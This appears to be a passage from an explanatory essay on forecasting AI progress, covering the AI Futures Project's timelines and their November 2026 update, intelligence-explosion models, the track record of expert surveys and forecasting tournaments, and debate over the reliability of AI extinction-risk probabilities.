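This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The result depends a lot on today's uplift, which nobody knows precisely. A METR experiment found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of 4. Starting from 4 and using the 3.5-month doubling time derived from such surveys, the calculation gives May 2027.

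The other new method uses AI companies' revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Revenue is harder to exaggerate than an employee's impression of their own productivity, since customers have to pay. But the rising growth rate partly reflects a change in the mix of companies. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company's growth rate rises.

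All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the authors find somewhat encouraging. Their own forecasts, which also consider other factors, were much further apart.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of Automated Coder | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
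| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's 90% date is 40 years later than Kokotajlo's, although they built the model together. All of these dates assume companies go as fast as technically feasible.

### What happens when AI does the research

An ordinary extrapolation assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. In the AI Futures model, AI can also change that pace. Once AI can write the code, it next needs *research taste*, the project's term for the ability to choose experiments worth running. As AI takes over more of the research, it can start the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.

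The forecasts are sensitive to how strong this feedback is. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because the new version assumed a smaller speed-up from AI in the years before full automation.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) sets out the evidence for such a loop. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the paper, "some tentative extrapolations" point to the automation of months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The calculation above gives a similar date. An 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026 that doubles every four months would reach three working months, or about 500 hours, around the middle of 2028.

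Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further improvement is harder to find. Chan and colleagues express this balance as r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and that the first doubling takes six months. In the simplest version of the model, the next doublings take this long:

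| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 3 months |

With r at 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, so a workforce twice the size takes twice as long. With r at 1.5, the workforce grows faster than the amount of research needed. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited, and r could also fall as the easier discoveries run out.

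Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects to a different feature of such models. In the standard equation, the rate of improvement is proportional to a power of the AI's current capability:

dA/dt = kA^p

If p is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Nobody expects this literally, but it means that A grows extremely fast just before that date. Ord points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, although in practice someone has to build a new system before it can help with the next one. He calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If it can't fall below, say, three months, there are at most four generations in a year. Capability could still grow faster than exponentially, but it could not become infinite at a finite date, however large each improvement was. That could happen only if the generation time shrank rapidly towards zero.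 According to Chan and colleagues, a training run can currently take three months or more, though companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

### The November 2026 update

Until late 2026, forecasters had little outside evidence of how strong the feedback was. Then METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI.

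Five days later, the AI Futures Project responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, whose full title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Counting 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In August, even their most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

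They now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At this milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027. The post estimates the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

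| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste continues to improve at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on a capability index continues to rise | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's published levels of research automation continue to rise | late 2027 |
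| Staff's self-reported speed-up continues to grow exponentially | mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most rely on data from one company, Anthropic, and some of those data are employees' estimates of their own productivity. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate their productivity, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. The earliest date also moved later when the authors kept only simulations with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of the simulations they had kept before.

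The METR report is a fragile basis for such a large change of mind. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in the published results, the 1.9-fold figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If we attribute 80% of the extra 0.4 to AI, its contribution is a 1.3-fold speed-up, not 1.7-fold. METR also warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But METR thought the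 figure could understate future acceleration if AI automates more of the research.

The update also shows how quickly such forecasts can change. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030. By November, he thought AI would likely reach a more demanding milestone by the end of 2027. The project has moved its dates later as well as earlier.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
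| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2027 the most likely year for AGI, authors' medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely during 2027 |

The first row comes from a note that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added to *AI 2027* because readers had mistaken 2027 for their median. The most likely single year usually comes before the median because waiting times have a long tail on the late side.

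### Reasons to expect slower progress

The strongest evidence against the early dates comes from work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses published OpenAI and Google figures on how often agents succeed at employees' real tasks. He finds that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after correcting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, they reach the same success rate on tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

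If we start the earlier calculation from 16 minutes instead of four hours, a working month is 9.3 doublings away. At four months per doubling that takes 37 months, so a forecast made in October 2026 would give late 2029. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work therefore delays the date by a fixed amount, and even a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

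OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives less discouraging figures for longer tasks. The success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at these lower success rates more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be getting better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones. That is good enough for an assistant whose work somebody checks, but an automated researcher would need to be more reliable.

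Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. This matters because the slow parts of a job limit how much speeding up the rest can help. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people needed as long as before for the remaining 20%, research would be only five times as fast. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use this rule, Amdahl's law, to argue that each further step a company automates brings a greater speed-up than the last, so companies have a growing incentive to remove the people who remain. But they find that AI has taken over much less of the decision-making than of the coding.

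METR's latest tests suggest that judgement is still a weak point for AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November, ten days after the AI Futures update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This casts doubt on the February 2027 date in particular, because in the median simulation behind it, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. Designing tests is only one kind of research, but it requires research taste.

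It is also unclear how much of the recent acceleration is due to feedback. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in the computation used for training was not the cause, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

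If growth in spending has driven progress, a limit on money or chips would slow it. Chan and colleagues see several possible limits on inputs. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If those tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Internet text will also grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, although developers can get round this in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a model can learn from its own checked attempts. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle at Anthropic for the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and had little confidence in this conclusion.

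These arguments count more against 2027 than against the few years after it. Thezvi thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development.

### What surveys add to the models

A survey can show how unusual a model's forecast is. In 2023, the ESPAI's aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027. HLMI is a harder target, because it includes physical tasks and a condition on cost, and the survey's respondents answered three years earlier. Even so, the project's forecast is clearly far from the middle of the field. That is a good reason to check its assumptions carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since most respondents had presumably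 never built such a model and none had seen the evidence from 2026.

Surveys also supply some of the numbers used in models, such as the coding uplift that Anthropic's staff report. People can probably judge their present work better than the date of an event decades away, but the gap between a 12-fold personal speed-up and a twofold speed-up of the company shows how far off their answers may be. A model that projects hardware, data or funding could similarly use answers to the ESPAI's question about how much slower progress would have been with less of each.

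In his essay *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, drew on the 2016 ESPAI survey, Cotra's model-based report and several other methods to estimate a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He thought there was no expert consensus for or against such dates, because no established field studied the question. He argued that people should take the possibility seriously without waiting for a consensus that might come too late.

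Models have not produced a consensus either. In *Literature Review of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Timelines* (2023), the research organisation Epoch found that models based on the details of AI development, such as Cotra's, tended to give earlier dates than models based on general patterns in the history of technology. Tom Davidson's model, which is of the second kind, treats AGI as one of many ambitious research goals and is based on how often such goals succeed in a given year. Its median was later than 2100. Epoch also found that forecasts based on people's judgement were mostly closer to the detailed models, and often earlier still. This agreement is weaker evidence because the two kinds of forecast are not independent. Forecasters have often read the models, and modellers choose many of their inputs by judgement.

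## How accurate have the forecasts been?

In 2016, AI researchers were about right on how many of 32 tasks AI would be able to do by early 2023. In 2022, they thought several tasks were years away, but ChatGPT could do them within four months. Most forecasters have since underestimated AI's scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems that developers use to compare models. Nobody can yet score a forecast of HLMI by 2042, and it is hard to judge its reliability from these shorter-term results.

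A single forecast is difficult to score, because a 50% chance by 2023 is compatible with either outcome. Scorers therefore combine many forecasts. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability p that someone gave an event and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

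### Tasks from the researcher surveys

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, Levermore (2023) applied this measure to the first ESPAI round and got 0.21. By his count, the respondents had expected AI to reach nine milestones by then, and it had reached ten. They would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29).

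The respondents' score of 0.21 is little evidence that they knew which tasks AI would manage first. Someone who knew only that AI would manage ten of the 32 tasks, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored the same. The respondents do deserve credit for getting the total about right without that hindsight.

The 2016 and 2022 dates in the table come from Alexander's comparison in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and the 2023 dates come from Grace and colleagues.

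| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | 2023 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | within ten years | done in 2019 |
| Write a history essay that would get a high grade at school | 2023 | 2025 | within ten years | done by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | within ten years | probably done in 2025 |
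| Fine-tune a language model from a one-sentence instruction | not asked | not asked | by 2028 | probably done by 2025 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | not asked | not asked | by 2028 | probably done, but no agreed test |
| Write a song that passes for a new one by a particular artist | 2026 | 2027 | by 2028 | unsettled |
| Fold laundry as well as a person | 2021 | 2027 | within ten years | not done by 2023 |

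The best evidence for the Putnam competition comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The best human entrant scored 90. DeepSeek ran the test itself, on an exam that was almost a year old.

The evidence on fine-tuning is less direct. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning problems, one of which is to fine-tune the language model GPT-2. According to Epoch AI, the highest-scoring model at the end of 2025 averaged 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts, but it had attempted only five of the seven problems. RE-Bench also provides starting code, while the ESPAI task requires the system to find and download a model by itself.

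Whether AI can already build the payment website or write the song depends even more on who is judging. Coding agents can produce a working site with a payment page from a written specification, but the survey also requires "secure payment integration" and doesn't specify who should check the security. The song has to fool experienced listeners who know the artist's work, which is much harder than fooling a casual listener.

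Even the older tasks are open to dispute. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players at the strategy game StarCraft II, but the survey requires a system that plays from a video of the screen and wins at least half its games against the best humans. Levermore changed his verdict on StarCraft two days after he published his scores. Alexander marks speech transcription as done in his table for the 2016 forecasts but as not done in his table for 2022. He counts six tasks that came earlier than the 2016 respondents forecast and six that came later, but his table seems to show eight that came later.

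### What went wrong in 2022

The 2022 respondents predicted that AI would reach the survey's poker milestone in 2027, eight years after a program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion. They predicted that AI would be able to write simple Python code in 2025, although it had been able to since 2021. AI Impacts had kept these tasks so that the two survey rounds would match, and respondents may have assumed that questions about things AI could already do referred to harder tasks.

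That excuse doesn't apply to the five tasks that the judges in Alexander's comparison credited to ChatGPT. The respondents had expected AI to need between four and ten years to do these tasks, but OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after the survey closed.

Alexander also reports that AI had completed nine of the tasks by 2023, all earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and that no task was late. The earliest date they had forecast for any task was 2024, so any task completed by 2023 had to be early and none could be late yet. It is more telling that the respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being completed so early. If their probabilities had been accurate, this should have happened to about three of the 32 tasks at most. However, a single system completed several of the eight, so they should not be counted as eight separate mistakes.

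One possible reason is that people tend to give the same number of years from the present whenever they are asked. If researchers always say that a moderately hard task is about six years away, and AI does it in 2023, the 2016 forecast will be off by only one year and the 2022 forecast by five. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical task moved three years later, which is half the shift expected if respondents always gave the same number of years. Alexander connects this with *Platt's law*, the joke that human-level AI is always 30 years away. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to do the tasks and the order in which it did them.

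### An unsolved mathematics problem

The largest miss may be on solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics without further human help, a task AI Impacts added in 2023. Examples include the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. In 2023, respondents expected AI to do this about 20 years after writing a bestselling novel, which AI Impacts put at around 2030. Todd reports that the median date for the mathematics task was about 2054 in the December 2024 round.

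In September 2026, OpenAI published a claimed solution to one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and that doing so could take several years. If the proof holds and the model worked without human help, a forecast less than two years old was wrong by about 28 years.

LEAP's experts were closer, at least on an easier version of the question. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd, who is on the panel, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

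### Tournaments and panels

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and experts predicted the best scores that AI would reach by June 2025 on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published the probabilities that each group had given to the actual outcomes.

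| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuaLITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

An event with a 21% chance happens about one time in five, so no single row proves that anyone was wrong. All three scores were higher than most participants expected, but the results are not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all three. The superforecasters did worse on every benchmark.

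The institute found a similar error in biology. It asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters about AI abilities that could raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Most of the experts expected AI to cross one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

LEAP's panellists underestimated AI progress in coding. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast.

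The forecast did miss, but a reader pointed out in the comments that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, chance has a large effect on the score, and GPT-5.2's true success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%.

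An older tournament on Metaculus had more mixed results. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters with money at stake had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computation, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. AI also seems harder to forecast than most subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, in which the site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on average, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI.

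### The forecasts for 2025

In the 2025 round of the AI Futures survey, 421 people forecast how AI would develop that year. Most had found the survey through the website AI Digest. The survey's median date for HLMI was 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The starting values for RE-Bench, SWE-bench and FrontierMath in this table include the scores of OpenAI's o3 model.

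| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
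| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with one clear underestimate (Cybench) and one modest overestimate (SWE-bench Verified). Some forecasters had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high Cybench scores, because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. The timing of the survey helped accuracy. According to the AI Futures Project, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after OpenAI announced o3, which had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

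Revenue was the biggest surprise. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, but even tripling the true end-of-2024 total of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The same respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem by a factor of more than three.

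They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these medians is 0.26, about the same as the score for answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to tell much about the forecasters' skill.

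### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd looked back over 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they predicted for the next six months took six to 18 months. His main examples come from LEAP.

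| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | not given | 5.7% |
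| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion (all frontier companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Some of these results are less certain than they appear in the table. Todd gives 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% for what appears to be the same question. Both figures are well above the forecasts. Todd also cites an article in The Economist for the claim that AI has solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics, but in the article's web address this is something OpenAI "claims".

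Todd's choice of questions matters more, because most of his examples concern benchmarks and revenue, which have grown unusually fast. The AI Digest survey fits his conclusion less well. Its respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025, and they overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. A fairer summary would be that almost everyone underestimated benchmark scores and revenue.

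However, he is frank about his errors and explains them usefully. In early 2025, nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that, on a steady trend, a benchmark score's rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% will naturally expect another small increase, when the trend points to 8%.

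### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which describes an intelligence explosion in 2027, is one of the few well-known scenarios with enough dates and numbers to check. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote it, estimate that by August 2026 events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

AI 2027 came out in April 2025, 32 months before the end of 2027. If progress runs at 90% of the pace it describes, an event it places at the end of 2027 would happen after about 36 months, in spring 2028. At 70%, the event would happen after about 46 months, in early 2029. That is a small error for such an extreme scenario, and a delay is unsurprising because the forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year but had later median estimates. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

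Progress has been slower than the scenario on some measures, but revenue has been higher. The scenario's forecast was that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The grade of 70–90% covers only the early part of the scenario, when AI is still improving at a fairly ordinary rate. A good grade for 2025 and 2026 is only weak evidence about the controversial later part, when AI takes over the research.

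### Do experts predict better than other people?

For years, the standard evidence that experts predict AI's arrival no better than other people was a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. They collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Both groups most often chose a date 15 to 25 years away.

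The paper could not show that experts were no more accurate than lay people, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future, and two groups that name similar dates could both be right. In 2016, Katja Grace reported that the comparison itself rested on a spreadsheet error, since the data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The paper therefore does not support the claim that experts and lay people make the same predictions.

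Scored forecasts are better evidence, and experts have so far been slightly more accurate in them. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the actual benchmark results at least twice the probability that superforecasters did. Todd also finds that AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public. These results cover a few years and a few kinds of question. Progress was fast in those years, so anyone who expected fast progress would have done well. The experts' advantage would be more convincing if they had also done better on questions where progress was slow.

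### From benchmarks to human-level AI

Many people don't base their HLMI dates on benchmark scores, so even if their benchmark forecasts were years too late, their HLMI dates may not be off by a similar amount. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree more about what high scores mean than about how fast scores will rise. Someone like Erdil could therefore see AI master a benchmark earlier than expected and keep the same date.

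The 2025 survey supports this, since respondents who expected HLMI early were about as accurate as those who expected it late. The early group predicted higher benchmark scores, and the late group was slightly more accurate overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Suppose that a reader considers an early and a late date equally likely. If people with early dates had given the actual results a 30% chance, and people with late dates 25%, the results should raise her confidence in the early date only from 50% to

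30 / (30 + 25) ≈ 55%

However, ninety per cent of this survey's respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so we can learn little from their scores about someone who expects it in 2100. The 2022 tournament covers a wider range. Its experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and its superforecasters' was 2060. If the reader treats these as the two possibilities and repeats the calculation with the probabilities for MATH, her confidence in the earlier date rises to 70%. It rises to 78% with MMLU and 68% with QuaLITY. These aren't three independent pieces of evidence, because the same models produced all three results. The experts may also have forecast better because they knew more about language models, but the results are still some evidence for the earlier date.

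A second difficulty is that HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. The 2016 respondents predicted success at the Putnam competition about 25 years too late, but predicted laundry folding too early. If AI can do nine out of ten tasks a decade earlier than forecast and the last one a decade later, HLMI will arrive a decade late, even though most task forecasts were too cautious.

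AI also tends to do well on benchmarks before it can do the jobs they resemble. Benchmark problems are clearly stated and quick to mark, so companies can train their models on similar ones. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench has clean tasks with fast feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. A high score on RE-Bench therefore doesn't mean AI can do a researcher's job. Naam compared benchmarks with employees' real tasks at OpenAI and Google and found a gap of more than thirtyfold.

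The revenue figures are the best reply to this argument. Companies would hardly pay nearly five times as much for models as they did a year earlier if the models were good only at tests. Even a group that mostly expected HLMI within five years failed to predict this increase. Revenue growth shows that AI has become more useful, but it doesn't show how much of anyone's job AI can do alone, since a company may pay for a tool that makes its programmers faster and still need the programmers.

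Adjusting the latest forecast for the errors of 2022 could also correct the same mistake twice. The researchers who underestimated ChatGPT in 2022 forecast HLMI for 2060. By December 2024, when the forecast was 2042, respondents had seen two more years of progress and had presumably taken some of it into account. The 2022 errors are therefore a good reason to distrust the 2060 forecast, but a much weaker reason to change the 2042 one. The miss on the unsolved mathematics problem is more relevant because it comes from the same round as the 2042 forecast. But no human had solved that problem either, and HLMI only requires machines to outperform human workers, so the miss is limited evidence about when HLMI will arrive.

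Forecasts about ordinary work would be a better guide to HLMI than benchmark scores, but few of them can be checked yet. In Todd's one example, most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Their forecast was again too low, but by much less than for LiveCodeBench Pro.

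## How much weight can a probability of catastrophe bear?

Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of human extinction the way they can check a benchmark forecast after a year or two. Survival would be compatible with both a 5% estimate and a 0.5% estimate, and extinction would leave nobody to check. Critics therefore want governments to ignore such estimates. AI Impacts agrees that they are rough but thinks they are still worth having.

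### The sceptical case

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction to a claim that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years. Anyone would ask for evidence of that claim before preparing for the landing. Narayanan and Kapoor looked for the evidence behind the AI estimates and found none that should persuade a sceptic.

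As with HLMI, there are no past cases to count. Even when past cases exist, choosing a *reference class*, the set of cases to compare with, takes some judgement. For car accidents, different choices might change an insurer's estimate by about 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't use any of these to estimate how likely it is that someone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

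A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI, because the main unknowns are how technology and government will develop.

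That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good forecasting record is enough reason to trust it, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine a forecaster F who knows the true probability of every event, and a forecaster G who knows it too but never answers less than 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before F reliably had the better Brier score.

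The figure of a trillion questions is misleading because it applies only if F and G answer different questions, which makes the effect of luck much larger than the tiny difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 80,000 questions are enough. About 800 are enough if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen, but if the true figure is one in a million, almost certainly none will. Tournament organisers could therefore find out who exaggerates rare risks in general, but they couldn't show that a good record on, say, bank failures and volcanic eruptions carries over to AI.

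These probabilities are also hard to communicate. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower. Details can get lost when a figure is repeated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes a post by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who gave a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade". Shendruk objects that the figure makes a guess sound scientific, but then repeats it with a deadline of 2030. Spreading a 10% risk over four years instead of ten raises the annual risk from about 1% to about 2.6%.

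An outsider also cannot simply defer to the experts, because they disagree too much. Hanania reproduces a chart of estimates from 2022 that run from 0.1% to 100%. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says predictions vary widely "because we are clueless". She also thinks superforecasters, who gave one of the lowest figures, are probably closest to the truth, but making that judgment seems to require some idea of how large the risk is.

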